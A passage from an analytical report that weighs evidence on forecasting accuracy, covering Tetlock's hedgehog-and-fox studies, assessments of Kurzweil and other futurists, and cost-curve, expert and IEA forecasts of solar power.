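Muehlhauser also finds the random-guess baselines in the Tauri Group's studies unconvincing, and warns against drawing major conclusions from the 2018 study. One problem is that the 2018 study treats every forecast as a prediction of a date. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000. The 30% rule counts this as a success if the population passes that number at any time between 1994 and 2006. The population was growing by about 80 million a year, so the rule allows an error of almost half a billion people.

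These objections are strongest against the overall success rates. Comparisons within one archive are somewhat safer because the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. The finding that computing forecasts did better is therefore more credible than any single percentage, especially since several teams reached it using different rules. Differences in difficulty could still explain why one method or field did better than another.

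### What this implies about one cause and many

The closest comparison of the two styles in the archives is between trends and models in Mullins's 2018 data. Several of the models combine many variables, including the one in *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population, resources and pollution. On average, the models missed the date by slightly less than the trend lines did. They had a lower success rate, but that could be due to chance, their subjects or one NASA report. So the data aren't good evidence that adding variables helped or hurt.

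The labels also don't correspond well to the distinction between single-mechanism and multi-factor forecasts. Trend lines fit neither category, and a model with dozens of variables may still depend mainly on one mechanism, as *The Limits to Growth* depends on exponential growth within fixed limits. An expert's forecast may be based on one cause or many.

The Japanese surveys provide some evidence about obstacles, because the panels recorded why developments had failed to appear. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and in medicine it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures. In energy, transport and construction, cost was also a major obstacle, so a forecaster would have needed to consider more obstacles for a power station than for a drug. In the fourth and fifth surveys, the panels attributed around 30% of the failures to a rival technology. One of these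 failures was a worldwide network of ISDN, a digital telephone system, which had been expected by 2004. Someone who had listed the obstacles to ISDN could have correctly predicted that the network would not appear, but wrongly concluded that the world would lack digital connections.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, perhaps because effects depend on more causes, such as prices, laws and habits.

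Some forecasts in Kott and Perconti's sources directly contradict each other, and comparing them could have tested the styles. The novel and a magazine article predicted aircraft with lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft. Michael O'Hanlon, who had analysed the science behind each technology, predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have laser weapons. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters, partly because they had removed O'Hanlon's discussions of uncertainty.

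Researchers could learn more from these archives by returning to the original documents and classifying the reasoning behind each forecast. They would need many more documents than Mullins's 16. Researchers can learn a lot about a report's authors from sixty of its forecasts, but those forecasts count for little more than one case when comparing styles of reasoning.

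## Do forecasters with one big theory do worse?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years recording how experts thought as well as what they predicted, a combination that archives of technology forecasts lack. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that experts with one big theory did worse than experts who combined many smaller ideas. His questions were mostly about politics and economics and covered no more than about the next five years, so the result may not apply to technology.

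### Tetlock's hedgehogs and foxes

Each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength at the next election, keeping its position or gaining. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. In a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock said that 284 experts had made 28,000 forecasts. Validea's *Forecasters are Usually Wrong, But Foxes Are Better At It* gives more than 82,000 predictions, probably because it counts the three outcomes separately.

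Tetlock also used a questionnaire to place each expert's thinking style on a scale from "hedgehog" to "fox". The names come from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one great thing. Hedgehogs apply one grand theory, such as Marxism or libertarianism, to many subjects and are very confident about it. Foxes distrust grand theories, borrow from several and change their minds more readily.

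Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which Tetlock calls discrimination. The table comes from *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a review of the book posted on the blog Overcoming Bias. Higher scores are better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using several past values | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case | 0.035 |
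| Aggressive extrapolation of each case | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

Hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, did worse than random guessing. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, did better, but extrapolation beat them. The best statistical models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, compared with about 20% for the best foxes and less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. These models predict a quantity from its own past and the past of related quantities, so they combine several factors, but they take the weights from data instead of from a theory. One simple rule, assuming that events would happen as often as in the recent past, did no better than the hedgehogs.

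Hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own field than outside it, while foxes did the opposite. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs were especially weak on long-range questions in their own field. One likely reason is that they knew enough to explain away evidence against their theory. They also predicted too much change. Foxes more often expected things to stay roughly as they were, which was usually right.

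Tetlock measured how far the experts changed their minds when events surprised them. He compared each change with the one required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, given the expert's earlier statements. Foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. If the theorem required an expert to drop from 80% to 40% confidence in a theory, a typical fox would have dropped to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%. When events confirmed their views, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%.

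Considering many possibilities also made some forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some experts to work through several detailed scenarios before forecasting, hoping this would open their minds. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories and scored the same as before, but the foxes took them seriously and got worse. Each scenario seemed more likely once they had imagined it in detail, so the probabilities they gave to competing scenarios could add up to well over 100%. Someone who lists many ways for a technology to fail could likewise give each one too high a probability.

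Tetlock classified people rather than individual forecasts, as this report does. His hedgehogs relied on one theory, but they were also overconfident and slow to admit mistakes, and any of these traits could have lowered their scores. His data contain no separate score for forecasters who used a single mechanism but gave it, say, a 60% chance of holding and dropped it when the evidence turned. A bad record also doesn't refute the theory behind it. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) argues that a theorist's success or failure as a forecaster "sheds little light on the truth status" of the theory.

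### The thinking style of accurate forecasters

Tetlock next helped run the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. The team beat the other four in each of the first two years. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined more than 150,000 of the team's forecasts, made by 743 people about 199 events.

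The accurate forecasters tended to be intelligent, politically knowledgeable and open-minded. They spent longer on each question, revised their forecasts more often, and treated forecasting as a skill that needs practice. Their accuracy was fairly consistent over the two years, which is evidence that good forecasters are not merely lucky.

These results are better evidence for the fox's habits of thought than for listing many causes. Mellers and colleagues measured open-mindedness, the need to reach a conclusion quickly, and the fox or hedgehog style, and grouped these related traits into a single hypothesis about flexible thinking. The project's training taught people to start from similar past cases, extend persistent trends, average several estimates and use proven statistical models where these existed. These methods have little to do with listing causes, and much of the training was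 in extrapolation, which had beaten both foxes and hedgehogs in Tetlock's earlier study.

The questions had even shorter horizons. Forecasters had to predict whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011, and whether a barrel of oil would cost more than $115 that November. Over such short periods, the current state of affairs is a strong guide and slow drivers such as falling manufacturing costs have little effect, so the right theory about the next thirty years would give a forecaster almost no advantage.

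There is less evidence on longer-range forecasts. Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) analysed judgments that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders, so the value of deep knowledge seems to depend on the subject. Building a nuclear weapon takes years of technical work that a specialist can follow, so predicting it is closer to technology forecasting than most of Tetlock's questions are.

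### Kurzweil's record

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known technology forecaster with one big theory. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that people use each generation of technology to build the next one faster, so progress speeds up. This is a single mechanism, although Kurzweil usually gets his dates by extending curves.

Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, said that 115 of the 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off.

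Independent assessors were much less generous. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Two groups of volunteers rated these on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong later did the same with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book.

| Assessors | Year the predictions were for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
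|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers who answered Armstrong's call | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | About 24% | About 67% |

The software engineer Dan Luu argues in *Futurist predictions* (2022) that even the 2019 figures overstate Kurzweil's accuracy. Those figures pool all the volunteers' ratings. If you average the ratings for each statement instead, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". But averaging pushes disputed statements towards the middle of the scale, so it also makes "false" rarer. By this method, 32 statements (30%) were clearly false, compared with about half of the pooled ratings. Both methods show far more misses than hits.

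The assessors also gave Kurzweil full credit for easy predictions. Their instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. Among the predictions for 2009, one volunteer marked a prediction of intelligent roads for long-distance travel as false, but had to mark the next one, that local roads would remain mostly conventional, as true.

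Kurzweil made mistakes about hardware as well as about how people would use it. He was right that computing would keep getting cheaper and more powerful. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and one did in 1997. But he was often wrong about the hardware itself. For example, he expected chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, and manufacturers still use silicon. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought his software predictions had held up better. Speech recognition and translation did arrive, though about a decade late, and neural networks are now widely used.

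His clearest failures were predictions about how people would use technology. The 34 volunteers were unanimous on only five of the 2019 statements, all of which they rated false. These five described people using convincing virtual reality or three-dimensional projection in everyday life. Two other failed predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, came true for a while in 2020. The technology had been available for years, but it took a pandemic to make people use it that much. Faster computers made these changes possible but didn't determine whether or when people would want them.

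Kurzweil also applied his theory far outside computing. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year within a decade. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that growth had been steady or slowing since 1950, although the forecast required it to accelerate.

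### Luu's and Karnofsky's readings of the futurists

To find out which forecasting methods work, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so as not to choose forecasters by their results. Luu could not score most of them, including Alvin Toffler and Buckminster Fuller, because they had made too few clear predictions that had come due. The three who could be scored did badly. Luu then added some people remembered for being right.

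| Forecaster | Share right | What the forecasts relied on, according to Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Faith in quantum physics, computers and biotechnology |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Exponential progress almost everywhere |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | 10% | Extending existing trends |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Deep knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Betting against other people's bold claims |

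Luu blames the futurists' failures on applying one or two big ideas to subjects they understood only superficially, being too certain, and never examining their mistakes. Dixon, for example, correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread quickly, but didn't realize they would remove the need for extra lines. Kaku's forecasts also did poorly, even though he had interviewed more than 150 scientists.

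The successful forecasters knew their subjects well and criticised their own errors. Luu was particularly impressed by memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives predicted that the web browser would become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system. This is close to a single-mechanism forecast, since most of it follows from the growth of the internet. The executives differed from Kurzweil mainly in how well they knew the details. Luu's evidence is therefore stronger against applying one idea to every subject than against relying on one driver in a field the forecaster knows.

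Luu's evidence for what makes forecasters succeed is weak. Luu admits choosing the successful forecasters from memory, which favours people who happened to be right. Yegge made only nine scored predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years. Caplan's method cannot predict a big change until it is already likely. Luu also did most of the scoring alone, knowing how each person had reasoned.

A few months earlier, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had judged futurists more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were famous for their stories rather than their predictions. The table covers predictions for 30 or more years ahead and leaves out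 those that Arb found ambiguous or nearly right. "Difficult" predictions went beyond the trends of the time or were unusually detailed.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Effects on the economy or culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 58% (14 of 24) |
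| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 6% (1 of 17) |

All three were better at predicting what technology could do than what effects it would have. This matches Kurzweil's trouble predicting adoption and Wise's finding about older American forecasts. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover.

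Luu thinks Karnofsky judged the predictions too generously, and objects that near misses should count as wrong. Counting every ambiguous or nearly right prediction as wrong only lowers Asimov to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%, so this explains little of the gap between these scores and Kurzweil's 7%. The treatment of vague predictions matters more. Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, and for predictions that an existing problem, such as pollution, would become more obvious. Luu would not have scored either kind. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb estimated one from the average of the writer's dated predictions.

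Judgments about predictions vary even when scorers use the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model rescore one of Asimov's articles with Arb's system. The model's scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that appeared in both sets, and tended to be harsher on the other three.

Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky defended the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history against the objection that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. To answer that objection, he only needed to show that casual guesses about the next fifty years sometimes come true in surprising detail, as Asimov's did. Luu asked whether to trust particular forecasters who express great certainty, and even a 45% success rate is poor for that purpose. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident,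 and calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". But he has no benchmark for "fine", and the writers whose forecasts were scored gave so little reasoning that the scores can't show whether forecasts based on one cause or many did better.

### Do rare, large hits make up for the misses?

Defenders of hedgehogs compare them to baseball players who strike out often but hit home runs. Tetlock credited hedgehogs with predicting some events that most people missed, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. But they also predicted a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, none of which had happened by the time of his talk.

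Tetlock tested this defence by changing the scoring. He gave extra credit for correct predictions made with certainty, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and gave partial credit when experts said they had nearly been right. According to LeCompte, no reasonable amount of extra credit closed the gap, and partial credit closed it only when implausibly large. Foxes made fewer extreme predictions, but *Philip Tetlock's Long Now Talk*, another account of the 2007 talk, reports that the ones they made were better calibrated.

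A scoring rule may undervalue a hedgehog's warning about a disaster, but a fox's more accurate forecast can justify the same preparations. Suppose ten upheavals each have a 10% chance, and one of them happens. A hedgehog who gives each a 90% chance gets a Brier score of 0.73, and a fox who gives each 10% gets 0.09 (lower is better). If preparing for each upheaval costs $5 million and being unprepared for the one that happens costs $100 million, the hedgehog's followers spend $50 million preparing for all ten and save $100 million. The fox's followers would also prepare for all ten, because a 10% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $10 million. If preparing cost $20 million each time, the hedgehog's followers would spend $200 million to save $100 million, and the fox's would correctly do nothing.

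The defence of hedgehogs is stronger if the foxes would never have thought of the upheaval themselves. Tetlock said that the smartest foxes take fragments of ideas from many hedgehogs. So hedgehogs can be useful for suggesting what might happen, even if someone else should estimate how likely it is.

Kurzweil's bold predictions don't improve his record either. In the list Luu scored, Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as the absence of a giant economic collapse and the wide use of cochlear implants. Some of his supporters say he is right about what will happen but predicts it too early. That would be a serious fault by his own standard, since IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he took up forecasting because technology businesses so often fail through bad timing. He has also postponed some of his dates. In 2001 he expected life expectancy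 to start rising by more than a year per year by 2011, but in 2016 he expected it by 2029.

The case for Kurzweil could still get stronger. Karnofsky points out that if AI transforms the world this century, Kurzweil will look prescient, if somewhat early. That would be a major success, and progress in AI since 2022 has made it more likely. But someone reading Kurzweil in 2001 would have found his forecasts about AI and life expectancy side by side, both based on the same mechanism, and would have needed to know a lot about computing and medicine to tell which to believe.

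## Did a cost curve beat detailed models on solar power?

A simple curve beat the detailed models on the cost of solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) reports that the cost of building a solar power system fell by 15% a year from 2010 to 2020. Extending the long-run trend would have predicted a fall of about 10% a year, while the large models that inform climate policy predicted 2.6% on average. Solar allows an unusually direct comparison between styles of forecast because many people forecast the same quantity over the same years by different methods. But the more accurate method was mostly trend extrapolation, and people choose solar as their example because it became so cheap.

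### Two formulas for falling costs

The generalized version of Moore's law assumes that a technology's cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated μ at −0.10, which means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year, or 63% in ten years.

Wright's law uses cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, instead of time:

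cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^ω

Solar's 20% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production corresponds to an ω of −0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. After five doublings, cumulative production is 32 times its starting level and the cost is 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what it was.

The two laws agree while production grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r each year, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = ωr. Way and colleagues report that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by 44% a year for 30 years, which makes r about 0.365. Multiplying by ω = −0.32 gives −0.117, or a fall of 11% a year, close to the trend that Farmer and Lafond measured without using production data.

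### How accurate were the curves on past data?

Farmer and Lafond's main contribution was a way to know in advance how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. In most of their tests on past data, known as backtests, they estimated the trend from only five yearly changes in cost. In the simplest version of their model, a random walk with drift, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is roughly

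K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly noise, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term, τ, comes from future surprises, which accumulate. The second comes from having measured the trend imperfectly. If the slope is slightly wrong, the forecast drifts further off each year, so the squared error from this source grows with the square of the horizon.

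Solar's yearly noise is about 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five past changes, the bracket is 10 + 100/5, or 30, and the typical error is a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. With 33 past changes, the bracket falls to 13 and the typical error to a factor of 1.7. More history reduces the error, but the first term would remain even if the trend were measured perfectly.

The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Years of unusually fast progress tended to cluster, as did unusually slow years. The simple random walk leaves this out, so Farmer and Lafond added a term for it. At horizons beyond about 11 years, costs also tended to be somewhat higher than forecast.

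Their forecast for solar modules started from a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013. The full formula gives a central estimate of 22 cents for 2026, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 4 cents to $1.20. The Chinese export price in June 2026 was 11 cents, or roughly 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The comparison is imperfect because the original data weren't Chinese export prices. The price fell well below the central estimate but stayed inside the range, which is a modest success because the top of the range is 30 times the bottom.

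Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested whether extra variables help. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, they compared six formulas on 62 technologies. Some of the formulas combined two variables, such as time and cumulative production. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* notes that fitting more than one parameter to such short records often made forecasts worse, as expected from the bias-variance trade-off.

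The same work tested Wright's law on 51 products and found it about as accurate as the time trend. The reason, according to its equations, is that a forecaster can measure the effect of production precisely only if production has sometimes grown quickly and sometimes slowly, and for most products it had grown smoothly. The test also favored Wright's law by using production figures from the years being forecast, which no real forecaster would have.

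### Technologies whose costs didn't fall

A forecaster who expected every energy technology to get cheaper the way solar did would have been wrong about coal and nuclear power. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. In Farmer and Lafond's data, US nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over the decades. According to Way and colleagues, most technologies' costs stay roughly constant, and steep exponential falls are the exception.

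Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and Brazilian ethanol. They chose these using each technology's whole record, including data that didn't exist at the time of the early forecasts. Their results therefore show how well the method works for technologies that are going to improve, but forecasters don't always know which ones will. For solar, this was fairly easy to predict by 2010, after decades of falling prices, but would have been much harder in 1960.

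The 53 technologies are also a narrow sample. About three-quarters are chemicals or metals, such as polystyrene, ammonia and aluminium, and the records for many of these stop in the early 1970s. J. Doyne Farmer, an Oxford complexity scientist, wrote or co-wrote nearly all the main studies in favour of curves. Others can check the backtests, but comparable tests by researchers with no stake in the method would be more useful than more tests from the same group.

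### Curves against expert judgment

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran the fairest comparison so far in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists one by one to assign probabilities to a range of future costs. The team collected elicitations made between 2007 and 2016, produced forecasts from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws using only earlier data, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. They could do this for six energy technologies.

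The curves' central estimates were closer than the experts' to the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, and the curves' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained that cost much more often. The experts' ranges tended to be too narrow, the same overconfidence that Tetlock found in political experts.

Both methods had central estimates above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this probably happened because the whole energy sector changed as governments introduced subsidies and targets and markets responded. Since one cause may explain most of the misses, they are closer to one or two independent results than to five. The forecasts also looked at most ten years ahead. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, one author's research centre, the team warns against concluding that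 curves generally beat experts.

Wind power specialists made the same mistake on a larger scale. In *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, Beiter, Wiser and colleagues repeated a 2015 survey in 2020 and found that experts' cost forecasts had halved. Social pressure may be part of the reason. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar costs already had.

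Nobody recorded how many causes each expert weighed, so their estimates may not be multi-factor forecasts. But experts can consider factors that a cost curve leaves out, such as a new cell design or a looming shortage. On this evidence, this advantage didn't make up for their caution.

Expert knowledge may be more useful as an input to a cost curve than as a direct forecast. Nobody can measure a learning rate for a technology with little history, such as advanced geothermal power. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts judge only the engineering, which they know. They rate how complex a design is and how much each unit has to be customised. Researchers then project its costs from how fast costs fell for similar technologies. When they checked the method against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power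 (which uses mirrors to make heat), 83 to 100% of the actual costs fell inside the projected ranges.

### Why the energy models were so far off

The most detailed forecasts came from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Governments and the UN's climate panel use them to compare policies. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from these models for the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. In every projection, the cost fell by less than 6% a year.

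| Forecast from 2010 | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2,905 model projections | 2.6% | 77 |
| Upper limit of the model projections | 6% | 54 |
| Continuing the long-run trend | 10% | 35 |
| What happened | 15% | 20 |

The trend line was off by a factor of nearly two, and the average model projection by a factor of nearly four.

Way and colleagues blame a few assumptions that modellers imposed on the models. Many models contained a floor cost, below which solar could never fall, but the actual cost fell below one floor after another between the late 1990s and 2020. Others capped how much solar a country could build, or how fast it could expand. Way and colleagues call these limits arbitrary and say they know of no good evidence for cost floors.

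Errors of this kind reinforce themselves. Most of these models calculate the cheapest mix of energy sources over time, so if the modeller assumes that solar will remain expensive, the model includes little of it. If costs in the model depend on production, they then stay high, which seems to confirm the assumption. A cap on construction starts the same cycle by limiting production, which keeps costs high.

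The detailed models' poor forecasts don't show that considering many factors was a mistake. Wright's law was already common in energy models, so many of them included the mechanism that would have given a better answer, but they also included limits that overrode it. The thousands of projections also came from a much smaller number of models whose builders shared assumptions, so adding more projections couldn't remove the shared error.

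Cost floors are sometimes justified. Farmer and Lafond themselves use one for coal power. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from a coal plant, and the price of coal has shown no downward trend in more than a century, so cheaper boilers and turbines can reduce the total only so far. That floor is based on the measured price history of one component, whereas the solar floors were mostly based on a feeling that costs couldn't keep falling as they had.

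A shortage of polysilicon pushed module prices well above the trend for several years in the 2000s. A forecaster who predicted the shortage would have been more accurate than the cost curve for a while, but by the end of 2010 new polysilicon plants had opened and prices were nearly back on the curve. High prices had given manufacturers a reason to end the shortage, a response that forecasters can easily miss when they list obstacles.

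### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The best-known misses concern how much solar power people would build rather than its cost. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a famous chart of the report's main scenario. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey describes how each edition started from the latest, higher figure for yearly installations and then projected that installations would stay about level.

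| Forecaster and year | Projection for new solar capacity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2018 | Falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035 | Over 600 GW in 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | No more than 125 GW a year through 2024 | Passed by 2021 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124 to 157 GW in 2021 | Its own estimate rose to 160 to 209 GW |
| IEA, 2025, current policies | About 540 GW a year to 2035 | Over 600 GW in 2025 |
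| IEA, 2026 | 3,600 GW in total from 2026 to 2031 | Not yet known |

The 2018 projection comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the current-policies figure comes from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) puts the latest worldwide total at about 2,800 GW. PV Tech's account also includes Wood Mackenzie and BloombergNEF, research firms that sell forecasts to investors, which suggests that the problem went beyond one cautious public agency.

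The IEA replies that its long-range scenarios are not forecasts. The stated policies scenario, formerly the New Policies Scenario, describes what would follow if governments carried out the policies they had already adopted or announced. Governments then adopted more, so the condition didn't hold. This defence is reasonable for any single edition but weaker for the whole series, because a reader could see by about 2015 that governments kept strengthening policies and panels kept getting cheaper, and the projections still went flat after the first year. Way and colleagues treat such projections as forecasts that depend on a scenario. By that standard, the projections resemble a Wright's law forecast, which depends on an assumed amount of production.

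The reply also doesn't cover the agency's yearly report on renewables, which the agency does present as a forecast. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected nearly 600 GW of new solar in 2025, which was about right, and slightly less in each of the following three years. The newest forecast, reported in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026), averages 600 GW a year over six years, so the agency is again projecting that annual installations will stay about level. *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) reports on a new book about this habit. The agency could be right this time, since annual installations of any technology eventually stop growing, and slowdowns in China and the United States are specific reasons to expect that now.

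The agency's models did better on total energy demand. A study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found those projections largely accurate. Total demand changes slowly and depends on population, income and efficiency, none of which changes by 40% a year, so a model that adds up many modest influences should be able to project it.

Simple extrapolation failed on installations too, in the opposite direction. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond extended the exponential growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. If the world adds another 600 GW in each of 2026 and 2027, total capacity will reach 4,000 GW. At the output per panel in the IEA's scenarios, that would generate about 7,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or about 8% of the useful energy the world consumes. This makes the 20% figure too high by more than a factor of two, though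 Farmer and Lafond had offered it without error bars and warned that production strays from exponential growth more than costs do.

### Forecasts from S-curves

Growth can't remain exponential forever, so forecasters of adoption often use an S-curve, in which use spreads slowly, then quickly, then levels off near a ceiling. The ceiling is hard to estimate while growth is still fast. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, shows that standard fitting methods tend to put it too low, and that this bias can persist even when a technology has completed 30% of its growth. One slow year can look like the start of the plateau. So even forecasters who estimate the limit from data, instead of assuming one, may set it too low, as the energy modellers did, though by less.

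Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, using the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Use of these technologies grew along similar, slightly lopsided S-curves. The team used this shared shape to constrain each new forecast, so that it relied less on a few early data points. In backtests, central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when they looked decades ahead and started when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual use.

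For 2050 the method gives a median of 85,000 TWh a year from solar, about as much as all the useful energy consumed today, with a 90% range of 18,000 to 290,000. The median is above even the most ambitious scenarios from the UN climate panel and the IEA. For wind the range is 4,000 to 17,000 TWh, and the thesis, which gives a median of about 5,000, finds that this falls short of many climate scenarios. The scenarios would therefore be too pessimistic about one technology and too optimistic about the other, which a general bias against renewables wouldn't explain. (Forecasters have also been too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture.)

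The median forecast for solar would require about 49,000 GW of panels by 2050, assuming the same output per panel as the IEA does. Reaching that total would mean adding an average of more than 1,800 GW a year, three times the rate in 2025. The IEA expects no increase in the annual rate before 2031, so it should be easy to tell within a few years which forecast is closer.

The S-curve forecast draws on a database that includes only technologies with a complete S-curve, so it leaves out those that stalled early or never spread. A forecaster in 2026 can't be sure that solar belongs with the successes. The forecast's range is also sensitive to choices in the method. The thesis, finished the same year, gives nearly the same median but a range of 13,000 to 470,000 TWh.

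Earlier S-curve models had worse problems. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) examined several, including a detailed analysis of one that predicted the growth of solar and wind. They found overfitting, in which a model has so many adjustable parts that it reproduces the random bumps in past data. They also criticised modellers for selecting convenient data and adding assumptions to suit the case. All of these faults can improve a model's fit to past data while making its predictions worse, so only a test on data the modeller hasn't used will expose them.

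### Is a learning curve a mechanism or a trend?

Most of the evidence above supports learning curves as trends. The backtests didn't require knowing why costs fell, and Moore's law, which includes no cause, did about as well as Wright's. Way and colleagues use Wright's law for their own forecasts but say that experience "does not directly cause costs to drop". They regard experience as a convenient stand-in for research, effort and other things that tend to grow with production.

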